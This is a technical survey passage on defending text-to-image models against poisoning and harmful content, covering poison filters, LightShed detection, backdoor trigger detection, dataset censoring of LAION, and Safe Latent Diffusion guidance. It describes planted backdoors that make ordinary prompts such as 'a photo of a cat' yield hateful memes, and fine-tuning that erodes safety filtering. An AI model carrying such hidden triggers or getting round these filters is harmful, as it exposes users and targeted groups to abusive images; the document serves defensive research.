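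Attack success fell only slightly, partly because the attacker started with so many samples. A filter that catches 47% of 300 samples leaves 159, more than the attack needs. If the attacker had added only 100 samples, the same filter would leave 53. About 50 samples still gave a success rate of 70% to 80% in the earlier tests, so the filter would weaken the attack but not stop it. Filtering works much better against plain mislabelling. A caption-match filter would leave about 110 of 1,000 mislabelled pictures, and that attack needs several hundred.

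### Counting how often each word appears

A developer could also watch for a word that suddenly becomes more common. Shan and colleagues doubt that this would work, because word frequencies also change with the news, trends and the sources of the pictures. Random sampling alone causes differences too. When they repeatedly drew two sets of 500,000 pairs from LAION-5B, on average more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two sets. Adding 300 poison samples to their small model's training data changed the frequency of most targeted concepts by less than 30%. A detector sensitive enough to notice the attack would therefore also flag many harmless words.

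This test used a million training pictures, but counting words may work best in small updates, which are also where Nightshade needs the fewest samples. A random update of 100,000 pictures contains about 104 related to dragons, and chance alone would rarely change that number by more than about 30. Adding 100 poison samples would nearly double it. However, the developer would have to know how often the word should appear, which is difficult when the new pictures cover a narrow subject.

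### What false alarms do in a real dataset

Wrongly flagging 10% of clean pictures sounds tolerable until one considers how rare poison is. Precision, the share of flagged samples that really are poisoned, is

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)),

where r is the share of poison that the filter catches, f is the share of clean samples that it wrongly flags, and π is the share of the dataset that is poison.

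Suppose 300 of 100,000 pictures are poisoned. A filter that catches 47% of the poisoned pictures (r) and wrongly flags 10% of the clean ones (f) would flag 141 poisoned pictures and 9,970 clean ones, so only 1.4% of what it flags would be poison. Shan and colleagues report a precision of 63% for the caption-match filter at these same rates, which implies that more than a quarter of their test set was poison. Their figure of 73% for the loss filter implies more than a third. These precisions are therefore of little use for predicting how well the filters would work on web data.

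How much the false alarms matter depends on what the developer does with the flagged pictures. Checking 10,111 pictures by hand to find 141 poison samples would be tedious, and reviewers would probably miss the disguised ones. The developer could instead discard everything the filter flags. That would remove a tenth of the clean data, which may be acceptable in a dataset of hundreds of millions of pictures, but it would still leave 159 poison samples.

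Using the caption and loss filters together would catch more poison than either alone if they missed different samples. If their mistakes were independent, the pair would leave about 84 of the 300 poison samples and discard 19% of the clean pictures. Shan and colleagues did not report testing this combination. Both filters were general-purpose tools, not trained to recognise Nightshade.

### A detector trained on the poisoning tool's own output

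Nightshade is free to download, so a developer can run it on clean pictures to make as many poisoned examples as needed. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) used such tools to train a network that finds and removes the alterations. It detected 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged none of the clean ones.

The network is an autoencoder, but it doesn't try to rebuild the whole picture. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* describes how it suppresses the content of a picture x and outputs an estimate δ̂ of what the tool changed. The program then computes the entropy of this estimate,

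H(δ̂) = −Σ_k p_k log p_k,

where p_k is the share of points in the estimate that have the value k. A blank estimate has an entropy of zero, and a varied pattern has a higher one. If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the program flags the picture and subtracts the estimate to get a cleaned version, x − δ̂. This is possible because the tools leave regular patterns that the network can learn.

In the example with 300 poisoned pictures, a detector with these rates would find practically all of them without flagging any clean ones. A perfect score on a limited test set does not prove that false alarms never happen. But even if the detector flagged one clean picture in 10,000, it would flag about ten clean pictures along with the 300 poisoned ones, and its precision would still be about 97%.

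It is less clear how well LightShed works on tools it has not seen. Foerster and colleagues state that it generalises across techniques, so that one network can recognise pictures from several tools. According to The Digital Speaker's *The Art Wars Escalate*, a version trained on Nightshade also cleans pictures protected with Mist and MetaCloak, two other tools for artists and owners of photographs. This second-hand account from a blog is weak evidence for such an important claim. LightShed's project page describes the detection step more cautiously, as finding alterations made with "known poisoning techniques".

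In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations*, a separate team at the University of California, Davis ran LightShed with its original settings on pictures protected with Nightshade, Glaze or both, the tools it was designed to defeat. The team concluded that the alterations are consistently detectable. Treating a picture with Nightshade and then Glaze, as an artist might for extra protection, made the alterations easier to detect. The study's main set had only nine base pictures, each in four versions, and included no protection tool that was new to LightShed.

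A developer may not need to detect the alterations. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) showed that ordinary models for redrawing pictures can remove protective alterations without being trained to do so. But redrawing every picture in a large dataset would take a lot of computation and might change details in the clean ones.

These results show that Nightshade's poison is not inherently hard to find. It is hard to find with general-purpose filters, which its creators tested. They assumed that the developer had access to their method, but they did not train a detector on its output. A tool made for artists in general can hardly avoid this weakness, because developers can download it too. According to the LightShed project page, Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded over 8.8 million times in total.

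If an attacker keeps a method private, developers have no examples of it to train on. Detection then depends on how well LightShed detects unfamiliar alterations, and the evidence for LightShed is weakest there. An attacker could also design alterations to evade it.

LightShed also doesn't help against poison without hidden alterations. A caption-match filter can find mislabelled pictures, but the pictures to which Jang and colleagues added logos had accurate captions, and the logos were visible parts of the scene. A filter that looks for wrong captions or faint patterns would be unlikely to flag them.

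### Avoiding the noise levels where poison is strongest

If poison gets past the filters, the developer may still be able to change the training so that the model learns less from it. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (2025), studied this for textual inversion, a kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model a new object from a few pictures by training the vector of one new word and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The poisons were faint alterations that owners add to their pictures to prevent such training, so the "defender" here is someone who wants to train a model on protected pictures anyway.

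The caption helps the network predict the noise mainly at intermediate time steps, so the new word's vector also changes most there. At step 0 the latent contains no noise, so the network can't tell which noise the program drew, and its best guess is zero for any caption. At the last step the latent is almost all noise, so the network only has to copy its input.

The same limit applies to an attacker who chooses the alterations to maximize the network's errors. Styborski and colleagues compared the errors of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean pictures and 1,000 altered ones at 21 noise levels. The alterations increased the errors at low and middle steps but made no difference at step 0 or at high steps. They place most of the poison's effect between steps 0 and 600 out of 1,000.

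The alterations also changed which part of the picture the model learned from. Training on clean pictures reduced the model's error mainly on the object the new word was meant to describe. When the pictures were altered, the error decreased by the same proportion on the object and the background, so the model learned to associate the word with irrelevant content.

Their defence, Safe-Zone Training, has three parts. It compresses the pictures as low-quality JPEG files, which removes fine detail and replaces the carefully chosen alterations with something closer to random errors. It then trains only at high noise levels, and counts errors only on and just around the object. In symbols, it solves

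minimise over v: E[ ‖M ⊙ (ε_θ(z′_t, t, τ(y)) − ε)‖² ], with t ≥ t_min

- v is the vector of the new word, which appears in the caption y.
- z′_t is the noisy latent of the compressed picture.
- M is a mask with the value 1 on and around the object and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the mask and the error point by point.
- t_min is the lowest time step used in training, 500 in the full method.

The other symbols mean the same as in the ordinary training loss. The researchers measured the result by using DINOv2, a network that turns pictures into vectors, to compare the generated pictures with clean photographs of the object. The table gives averages over six kinds of alteration.

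| Training method | Similarity to the real object |
|---|---|
| No defence | 0.21 |
| High noise levels only | 0.22 |
| Mask only | 0.36 |
| JPEG only | 0.37 |
| JPEG and high noise levels | 0.43 |
| JPEG and mask | 0.45 |
| All three | 0.46 |
| Clean pictures, no defence | 0.46 |

The full defence restored results to the level of clean pictures and did better than three earlier methods, the best of which averaged 0.26. But most of the improvement came from compression and the mask. Avoiding low noise levels helped little on its own. It raised the score from 0.10 to 0.25 for one strong kind of alteration but lowered it for three weaker kinds. It helped more after compression, raising the average from 0.37 to 0.43. This supports the finding about where the poison acts, although that finding explains only part of the defence's success.

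Styborski and colleagues did not test Nightshade or any backdoor. Of their six alterations, the one closest to Nightshade also shifts a picture's latent towards that of an unrelated picture. The full defence raised the score for that alteration from 0.10 to 0.46, so compression is worth trying against Nightshade. Training only at high noise levels would be difficult for a whole model, because a model learns to draw fine detail at low noise levels. Textual inversion can skip those levels because the model can already draw fine detail. None of the defence's three parts should do much against a plainly mislabelled picture, because the cat is still visible after compression, at high noise levels and inside the mask.

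### Looking for a trigger in a finished model

People who download a model usually can't inspect its training data, so they have to test the model itself. General quality tests are not enough. Wu and colleagues point to a language model that someone had altered to state one false fact. It answered other questions accurately, passed safety evaluations and was uploaded to Hugging Face.

Truong and colleagues note that a trigger produces the attacker's result consistently, so even a short one has an unusually strong influence on the picture. Some detectors look for this influence. T2IShield examines the cross-attention maps, which normally have a different shape for each word. When a trigger controls the picture, the maps of the other words look alike. Other detectors remove the words of a prompt one at a time and measure how much the network's neuron activations change. A word is suspicious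 if removing it has a far larger effect than removing any of the others.

These ideas suit triggers such as a strange character or a rare word, which would normally have little influence on a picture. Some newer attacks should be harder to detect. The semantic backdoor by Chen and colleagues, for example, responds to a whole scene, and leaving out any one of several elements often turns it off. Several words may therefore have a strong effect without any of them standing out, although a method that compared whole phrases might still detect the backdoor.

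An ordinary word used as a trigger is even harder to detect. In the prompt "a photo of a cat", the word "cat" determines nearly everything in the picture, even in a clean model. It dominates the attention maps, and removing it changes the network's signals a great deal, whether or not an attacker has linked it to a hateful meme. The prompt also contains no odd characters, rare words or strange combinations of words. Wu and colleagues conclude that the owner of an image service would struggle to find the affected prompt before it produced something harmful.

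The tester can then only generate pictures and look at them. Shan and colleagues counted 22,833 valid English words in the captions of LAION-Aesthetic, so a company could feasibly generate several pictures for each word. But those words form about 261 million pairs, and a planted prompt may be longer than two words. The company would also need a reliable way to recognise harm in all those pictures, and image classifiers often miss hateful memes.

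### Repairing the model

Further training on clean pictures is a common defence against backdoors. Wu and colleagues tried a small version of it on a model that drew an antisemitic meme for "a photo of a cat", fine-tuning it on ten pictures of a cartoon car with a matching prompt. The model learned to draw the car, but its pictures for the cat prompt were still over 75% similar to the meme. The fine-tuning had done little to remove the meme, which had scored about 80% in their other tests.

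This is weak evidence against fine-tuning in general. The training used only ten pictures, and none showed a cat, so nothing in it would have corrected what the model drew for "cat". But the experiment shows that a company can adapt a poisoned model to its own needs without removing the poison.

Training on many more clean pictures doesn't help much if few of them concern the poisoned word. This may be why Nightshade's effect largely survived training on another 200,000 random clean pictures. Shan and colleagues put the share of captions with the word "dog" at 0.1%, so a set of that size would contain only about 200 such captions.

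Correct pictures seem to repair mainly the prompts close to them. In another experiment, Wu and colleagues included correct pictures in the training data along with the poison. Ten pictures of a cartoon car left the meme's score at about 80% for both "cat" and "dog". Correct pictures of dogs restored ordinary images for "dog", but lowered the score for "cat" by only about five points.

The most promising repair is therefore to retrain the model on the poisoned prompt with correct pictures. Wu and colleagues recommend that companies collect user complaints and do this whenever a prompt produces harmful images. They believe that this and checks on the finished images can effectively reduce the risk, but they did not test the repair. Retraining also begins only after someone has seen and reported a harmful image, and if the image is a hateful meme, that person may well belong to the group it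 insults.

Going back to a version from before the attack removes the poison more reliably, if the developer has one. Someone who downloaded an already poisoned model does not. Correcting only the reported prompt may leave other planted prompts in place, since Wang and colleagues put 500 backdoors into one model with little visible damage.

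## Removing harmful images before training

The filters and repairs described so far deal with what an attacker has added, and do little about harmful images that come from ordinary web pages with accurate captions. Developers can try to remove these images before training, which is called data censoring. Rando and colleagues recommended this after auditing the Stable Diffusion safety filter in 2022.

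### What web data contains without an attacker

Much of the public evidence comes from the LAION datasets, because outsiders can inspect them. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) examined LAION-400M soon after its release. Searches of the dataset for harmless words such as "aunty" or "Nigerian" returned pornographic pictures, and some results showed sexual violence.

The search software might have favoured such pictures, so they also counted entries directly. For each of three words, they took every entry with that word in its caption and checked the caption and web address for a short list of sexual terms.

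| Word in the caption | Entries | Entries with a listed term | Of these, labelled unsafe by LAION |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 34.1% | 1.4% |
| Nun | 16,766 | 16.4% | 9.9% |
| Latina | 37,769 | 28.2% | 8.6% |

LAION had estimated that less than 1% of the whole dataset was unsafe. The figures in the table are rough and probably too high, because the list included the word "hot", which also occurs inside "photo", and the paper describes only a simple text search. But the results from the search page leave little doubt that the dataset contained a lot of pornography, and that searches for some words for women and ethnic groups returned it.

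A larger dataset does not necessarily contain a smaller share of harmful material. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M with 12.8 million from the English part of LAION-5B, using a language classifier to score each caption for hateful, targeted and aggressive speech. The share of hateful captions reached 0.6% in the smaller dataset and 0.7% in the larger one, and the paper reports an overall rise of nearly 12% in such content. One possible reason is that LAION had accepted worse matches between image and caption for the larger dataset. The rise is modest and was measured with a single classifier.

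*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), from the Stanford Internet Observatory, reports the most serious finding, that LAION-5B contained links to child sexual abuse material. The search combined cryptographic hashes, perceptual hashes and image analysis, according to *AI from Google Stable Diffusion and others poisoned by CSAM* (2023), a post on curtismchale.ca that repeats press coverage. LAION's 2024 announcement of a cleaned dataset says the search found 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse material, or 0.000017% of 5.8 billion links. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset would possess such material unless they had taken extraordinary steps to avoid it.

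LAION withdrew the dataset at once. The Stanford report recommended that, where feasible, developers stop distributing image generators trained on it, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared in August 2024. Two child-protection organisations supplied about 16 million hashes of known abuse material, and Thiel supplied more. LAION compared them with hashes of its own images, so its staff never had to open a suspect link. LAION had computed its hashes in early 2023 as a defence against poisoning, after Carlini and colleagues showed how attackers could swap the images at listed addresses.

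The comparison found 2,236 links, including Thiel's 1,008, and LAION removed them all. LAION calls this number an upper limit because many of the links were probably dead. But the limit applies only to material the organisations already knew about, because a hash list can't identify a picture that nobody has reported.

### How a filter decides what to remove

Hash lists suit illegal pictures that specialists have already catalogued. For broader categories such as violence or nudity, the developer needs a classifier that can judge new pictures. Censoring then takes four steps:

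1. The developer defines a category and collects examples that belong to it and examples that don't.
2. A classifier learns from these examples to give any image x a score s(x) between 0 and 1, where a higher score means that the image is more likely to be harmful.
3. The developer chooses a threshold θ.
4. A program drops every image with s(x) > θ, and the model trains on the rest.

A lower threshold removes more harmful images, but also more harmless ones. For one version of Re-LAION-5B, LAION removed 65 million entries (1.1%) that scored above 0.95 and had suspicious words in their text. For a stricter version, it removed everything above 0.45, which was 176 million entries (3.0%). *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) used a threshold of 0.2 on LAION-Pop, a smaller selection from LAION-5B, and still kept over 90% of the images.

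OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company built its filters for an image generator released in 2022. OpenAI chose two categories, graphic violence and sexual content, and began with a few hundred examples of each. It then improved the classifiers in rounds. To reduce false alarms, people labelled pictures the current classifier had flagged. To reduce misses, OpenAI looked for harmful pictures the classifier tended to get wrong, searched the dataset for similar ones and had people label those.

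OpenAI set the thresholds to remove nearly all the harmful pictures, even if that also removed many harmless ones. It reasoned that teaching a model something new later is much easier than making it forget something it has learned.

### What filtering costs

The DALL·E 2 filters removed about 5% of the dataset, mostly images that did not break OpenAI's rules. To see the effect, OpenAI trained two copies of an earlier model, one on filtered and one on unfiltered data. The filtered model generally generated less violent and sexual content when prompted for it, but it was also more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered model produced more men than women, while the filtered one produced almost only men.

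A count of caption words pointed to the cause. The filters had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by only 6%. OpenAI suggests that the web shows women in sexualised ways more often than men, and that the classifiers may have been biased too.

To correct this, OpenAI gave each remaining image a weight in the training loss. It trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set the weight to

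w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x).

If the classifier gives a probability of 0.8 that an image is from the unfiltered set, the weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the image counts four times. This gives more influence to the kinds of image that the filter had made scarce. With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within about 1% of their original values. However, the correction might partly undo the filter, because a harmful image that slips through probably resembles the ones removed and so may also get a high weight.

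OpenAI loosened the filters for its next model, DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that this gave OpenAI more training data and reduced the bias against images of women. The company also relied on other safeguards, such as having ChatGPT refuse some requests.

Stability AI also moved from strict to looser filtering. It removed sexual images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2.0, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that people who make such images considered the model unhelpful. The paper reports a strong association between filtering and less sexual use across versions, but notes that changes in the models' design or in users' preferences may have contributed. For version 2.1, Stability AI continued training with a looser threshold, which let back in some images the strict one had excluded. A model therefore stays censored only if its developer applies the same filter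 at every later stage.

### How many harmful images get through, and how much they matter

Even a very good filter misses many images at web scale. The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that the 176 million entries above LAION's stricter threshold are all harmful, and that no others are. A filter with 99% recall, which removes 99 of every 100 harmful images, would leave

176 million × (1 − 0.99) = 1.76 million.

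That is only 0.03% of the 5.6 billion images that remain. How worried the developer should be depends on whether the number of harmful images or their share of the dataset determines their effect on a model.

In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image model on different datasets. They used up to eight million images, most of them distinct and all made by other generators. A classifier called LlavaGuard sorted these images into safe and unsafe. Each trained model then generated 10,000 images, 9,000 of them from prompts designed to produce unsafe images, and LlavaGuard classified the results.

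| Training images | Unsafe images among them | Unsafe share of training data | Unsafe share of generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

Between one and eight million training images, the damage depended on the share of unsafe images rather than their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images did more damage among one million images than among eight million, but when the share stayed at 1.2%, there was no significant difference between the two sizes. Training twice as long on data with a 0.6% share didn't raise the rate. A model trained on only 100,000 images with a 1.2% share did significantly worse, at 23.5%, possibly because such a small set has little variety.

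Friedrich and colleagues summarise the results with a curve,

q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 · pⁿ / (1.2ⁿ + pⁿ), with n = 1.16,

where p is the unsafe share of the training data and q that of the generated images, both in percent. The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, with half of the total increase reached at a share of 1.2%. For the illustrative 0.03%, it gives an increase of about 0.15 percentage points. That extrapolates far below 0.6%, the smallest share above zero in the study, but it suggests that a 99% filter would remove most of the harm that filtering can remove at all.

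The share of harmful images can differ widely between words, even when it is low overall. In the experiments by Shan and colleagues, the images a model generated for a word depended mainly on the training images related to that word. If the harmful images that survive filtering are concentrated around a few words, as harmful images were around sexual terms in LAION-400M, the model could still generate harmful images for those words even though the dataset looks clean on average.

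Filtering did not measurably worsen FID, CLIP similarity or a score that predicts human preferences, but these measures would not reveal the kind of gender bias that OpenAI found.

The unsafe training images made no difference to the results for the 1,000 harmless prompts, where about 1% of every model's images were unsafe. This may not hold for raw web data. The captions in this study came mostly from curated or machine-written sources and probably describe explicit pictures as explicit. In LAION-400M, pornographic pictures turned up under ordinary words, which could teach a model to produce them for ordinary prompts.

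Censoring the training data helps, but the cleanest model in the table still produced unsafe images for about one prompt in six. There are several reasons why removing the unsafe data isn't enough.

### Harm that the classifier does not recognise

A classifier can detect only the kinds of content it was trained to detect. OpenAI's filters for DALL·E 2 covered violence and sexual content, so a hateful cartoon without either would have passed. Birhane and colleagues found that filtering LAION by scores computed from the images still left hateful captions in the dataset. Replacing the captions would avoid that problem but would not remove hateful images.

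Classifiers also disagree about what is unsafe. When Friedrich and colleagues ran four of them on the same 7.94 million training images, LlavaGuard flagged 1.2%, two others flagged 1.7% and 2.4%, and LlamaGuard flagged 12.8%. They agreed more closely on 1.5 million real web photographs, of which 6.1% were flagged by at least one of the four. None of those photographs had a supplied safety score above 0.5. Some of these flags must be false alarms, but "0% unsafe images" means only that a dataset met the standard of whoever filtered it.

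Even for child abuse material, classifier scores were not enough. According to the log of LAION's clean-up, 92 of Thiel's samples scored below 0.95, although LAION gives 0.95 as the lowest score among the matches when explaining its threshold. LAION concludes that current filters alone can't guarantee protection and recommends that developers also use hash lists from expert organisations.

Finished models show signs of uneven filtering. Friedrich and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the unsafe share of their images rose by about six percentage points a year. Nudity stayed flat while hate and self-harm rose most steeply, as expected if developers mainly filtered sexual content. But newer models also produce more realistic images and follow prompts better, which would raise the measured rates even if filtering had not changed.

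### Harmful pictures made from harmless parts

A text-to-image model is useful because it can combine things that never appeared together in its training images. It can draw an astronaut on a horse if it has learned astronauts and horses from separate pictures. A model that has learned people, knives and red paint from harmless pictures likewise has most of what it needs to draw a violent scene, and filtering out harmful images would not remove those pictures.

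Friedrich and colleagues think that most of the unsafe images from their cleanest models come from the generator's ability to combine what it has learned. To check whether LlavaGuard had missed unsafe training images, they kept only images that all four classifiers accepted, and the rate of unsafe outputs fell from 16.6% to 13.6%. Training on filtered real photographs instead gave 23.1%. Replacing the text encoder with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to unlearn unsafe content, lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, so the encoder accounts for part of the effect. They attribute the rest to the generator.

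They reached this conclusion by ruling out other causes and did not trace any unsafe image back to its harmless parts. The size of the effect is also uncertain. A quarter of the way through training, LlavaGuard rated 33.5% of the pictures from the model that had seen no flagged images as unsafe, and the rate fell by about half as the pictures improved. LlavaGuard therefore probably mistakes some badly drawn pictures for unsafe ones, and may still do so at the end of training. Two of the other classifiers put the fully trained model's rate at 9.2%. Combining harmless parts probably produces some unsafe images, but probably not all of the 13.6%.

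The rate per image also understates how easily a persistent user can get an unsafe image. Friedrich and colleagues used the model trained on filtered data to generate 16 images for each of 256 prompts. For 57% of the prompts, none of the images was unsafe, and for 2% all of them were. The other prompts, about 41%, produced both safe and unsafe images, so a user who got a safe one could try again and might get an unsafe one.

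### Harm that depends on context or on who is shown

Some pictures are harmful because of facts that aren't visible in them. Human Rights Watch reported 399 links in LAION-5B to pictures that might reveal private information about children. None of the pictures was illegal, and LAION could confirm private information in only some of them, but it removed every match as a precaution. An image classifier would have been unlikely to flag an ordinary family photograph.

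A sexual image of a real person who never agreed to it may look the same as one of a consenting adult. A model can also produce such an image from harmless portraits of that person, so a developer who relied only on censoring the training data would have to remove the portraits too.

Whether an image is hateful often depends on context too. For example, many people don't recognise the cartoon memes in the experiments by Wu and colleagues as insults. In the 2026 study, nudity and sexual content in the generated images rose with the unsafe share of the training data (a rank correlation of 0.96 for each), but hate and self-harm showed no significant correlation. Friedrich and colleagues suggest that a model needs examples to learn what nudity looks like, whereas a prompt may create a humiliating scene by arranging ordinary things. Hate and self-harm were also rare in their training data, at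 3.2% and 0.2% of the unsafe images, so an effect would have been harder to detect.

### What later training can add

People can still train a model on harmful images after its developer has filtered the original training data. Wu and colleagues used only 20 pictures to plant their hateful memes in Stable Diffusion 2, whose training data Stability AI had filtered. In Partnership on AI's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, the child-safety organisation Thorn likewise warns that people can fine-tune a well-intentioned developer's model to produce abuse material.

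Even fine-tuning on safe images can reduce the benefit of filtering. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their models on about 3,000 attractive pictures that all four classifiers had rated safe. The unsafe rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model trained on filtered data, and from 26.4% to 32.2% for the model whose data had been 9.6% unsafe, so filtering still helped, but less. The new pictures can't have taught the models unsafe content directly. The researchers think fine-tuning made the models more capable and realistic, so they drew more convincing versions of what the unsafe prompts described.

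### The case for censoring, from language models

The best evidence that removing harmful training data can have a lasting effect comes from language models. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, some of them on data filtered to remove biology text that might help someone make a weapon. The strictest filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, about 8% of the total. In a milder version, a classifier reviewed these documents during the last stage of training and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

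The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subjects and about as well as before on others. O'Brien and colleagues then simulated an attack by fine-tuning the filtered models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtering withstood up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as many as the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia articles quickly undid those protections but had no effect on the filtered models. Fine-tuning has to teach a filtered model the removed material from the beginning, but may need to make only a small change to restore knowledge that later training suppressed.

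The filtered models could still answer a question when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, and no defence withstood an attack that combined such passages with fine-tuning. Other researchers had found that removing toxic text did not reliably make models safer. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small part of the data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests.

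If the same distinction holds for images, censoring should work best for things with a specific appearance, such as nudity, and less well for hatred or humiliation, which is roughly what Friedrich and colleagues found. But an image model is probably easier to retrain. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good data may become a key obstacle for attackers. Their biology texts and questions came from WMDP, a larger collection that cost over $200,000 to make in total. The people who planted the hateful memes needed only a handful of pictures from a public forum, but the comparison is loose because they taught the model one picture rather than a whole category. A closer test would fine-tune a censored image model on the removed images and count the steps until it could draw them. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their censored model only on safe images.

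### What developers disclose

Outsiders can seldom tell how much a developer has filtered. The Qwen-Image-2.0 report mentions removing inappropriate content before the first stage of training, but *Video Deepfake Abuse* points out that the SDXL report gives no details about sexual content in the model's training data. *Haste Makes Waste?* notes that developers of image models usually don't disclose details of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues looked at leading AI developers more generally and found that several had mentioned filtering harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result.

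Without such details, a claim that a developer filtered its data is hard to interpret. Friedrich and colleagues point out that a company may remove only illegal material, such as child abuse images and sexual images made without consent. Its model could then meet the company's own safety policy and still do badly on a test that also covers hate, violence and self-harm.

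## Steering generation away from harmful content

Filtering the training data doesn't stop a model from drawing harmful images, so some developers also intervene during generation. Safety guidance adjusts the noise prediction at each denoising step to push the image away from unsafe content that the operator has described in words. It needs no further training and leaves the weights unchanged. An early version, Safe Latent Diffusion, builds on classifier-free guidance, a common way of making images follow their prompts.

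### How guidance strengthens a prompt

Developers once trained a separate classifier on noisy images and used it to steer each step towards pictures that it recognised as the requested class. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, got a similar effect without the classifier. During training, the program randomly drops the caption from some examples, so one network learns to predict the noise both with and without a caption. During generation, the network makes both predictions at every step, and the program combines them:

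ε̂ = ε_0 + g (ε_p − ε_0)

- ε_0 is the prediction without a prompt.
- ε_p is the prediction with the user's prompt.
- g is the guidance scale.
- ε̂ is the prediction that the sampling rule then uses.

The difference ε_p − ε_0 is what the prompt contributes. With g = 1, the formula returns ε_p. A larger g amplifies this contribution, so the images match the prompt more closely but vary less.

Probability theory helps to explain why this works. Apart from its sign and scale, a noise prediction approximates the direction in which the noisy image z becomes more probable. By Bayes' rule, P(z | prompt) / P(z) is proportional to P(prompt | z), the probability that an ideal classifier would assign to the prompt after seeing z. Guidance therefore favours images roughly in proportion to

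P(z) · P(prompt | z)^g.

Ho and Salimans caution that this is only an approximation, because a trained network's predictions do not in general correspond to any actual classifier.

### Subtracting an unsafe direction

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, added a third prediction, ε_u, for a text that lists unsafe content. Their default text has 20 terms, including hate, violence, nudity, blood, drug use and weapons. The difference ε_u − ε_0 shows where this text would pull the image, and the program subtracts a correction γ based on it:

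ε̂ = ε_0 + g (ε_p − ε_0 − γ)

If γ were always the whole difference ε_u − ε_0, the formula would favour images with a high ratio of P(prompt | z) to P(unsafe text | z). But it would also change every harmless image. Schramowski and colleagues therefore compute the correction separately for each number in the latent and apply it only under certain conditions:

γ_k = μ (ε_u − ε_0) + m ν_k

μ = min(1, s |ε_p − ε_u|) where ε_p − ε_u < λ, and 0 elsewhere

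ν_{k+1} = β ν_k + (1 − β) γ_k, with ν_0 = 0

- k counts the generation steps, starting from 0.
- λ is the threshold. A higher threshold lets the correction act on more of the latent.
- s is the safety scale, which sets how quickly μ reaches its maximum of 1.
- ν is the momentum, a running average of past corrections. It strengthens the correction where the program keeps pushing the same way.
- m sets how much momentum the program adds, and β how slowly the average changes.

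During a warm-up of δ steps, the program builds up momentum but does not yet apply the correction, so the picture's overall composition can form first.

The formula above corrects the upper bound on μ by using min where the paper prints max(1, |φ|), with φ = s(ε_p − ε_u). The printed expression is never less than 1 and has no upper limit, but the paper says that the method clips the factor to avoid visible faults in the image. The code in MindSpore Lab's *Safe Stable Diffusion*, a port of the Hugging Face software for this method, caps the factor at 1.

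### One number worked through

Suppose that for one number in the latent, the network predicts ε_0 = 0.10 without a prompt, ε_p = 0.14 with the prompt and ε_u = 0.16 with the unsafe text. The guidance scale is 7.5. Without safety guidance, the combined prediction is 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.14 − 0.10) = 0.40.

The medium setting has s = 1,000, λ = 0.01, m = 0.3, β = 0.4 and a warm-up of 10 steps. The calculation then runs as follows:

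1. The difference ε_p − ε_u is −0.02. This is below the threshold, so the correction applies.
2. The scaled difference is 1,000 × 0.02 = 20, which the program caps at 1.
3. Before momentum, the correction is 1 × (0.16 − 0.10) = 0.06.
4. If the three predictions stayed the same throughout the warm-up, momentum would raise the correction to about 0.086.
5. The combined prediction becomes 0.10 + 7.5 × (0.04 − 0.086), or about −0.24.

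The prompt had raised this number from 0.10, and safety guidance now lowers it. With the formula as printed, μ would be 20, and the result would be −8.6 even without momentum. The training noise comes from a standard normal distribution, where values that far from zero almost never occur.

The example also shows a weakness in the test for whether to correct. If all three predictions had the opposite sign, the situation would mirror the first, but ε_p − ε_u would be +0.02, which is above the threshold, so the medium setting would make no new correction. Schramowski and colleagues intend the test to find the parts of the latent where the prompt leads towards unsafe content, but it does so only roughly because it uses a signed difference.

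The extra prediction also slows generation, because the network runs three times per step instead of twice. Denoising therefore takes about 50% more computation.

### The I2P benchmark

Schramowski and colleagues built a test set called Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) to measure the effect. They chose seven categories (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity) and described them with 26 keywords. For each keyword, they searched Lexica, a website that collects images people have made with Stable Diffusion, and took the prompts of the top 250 images. Removing duplicates left 4,703 prompts.

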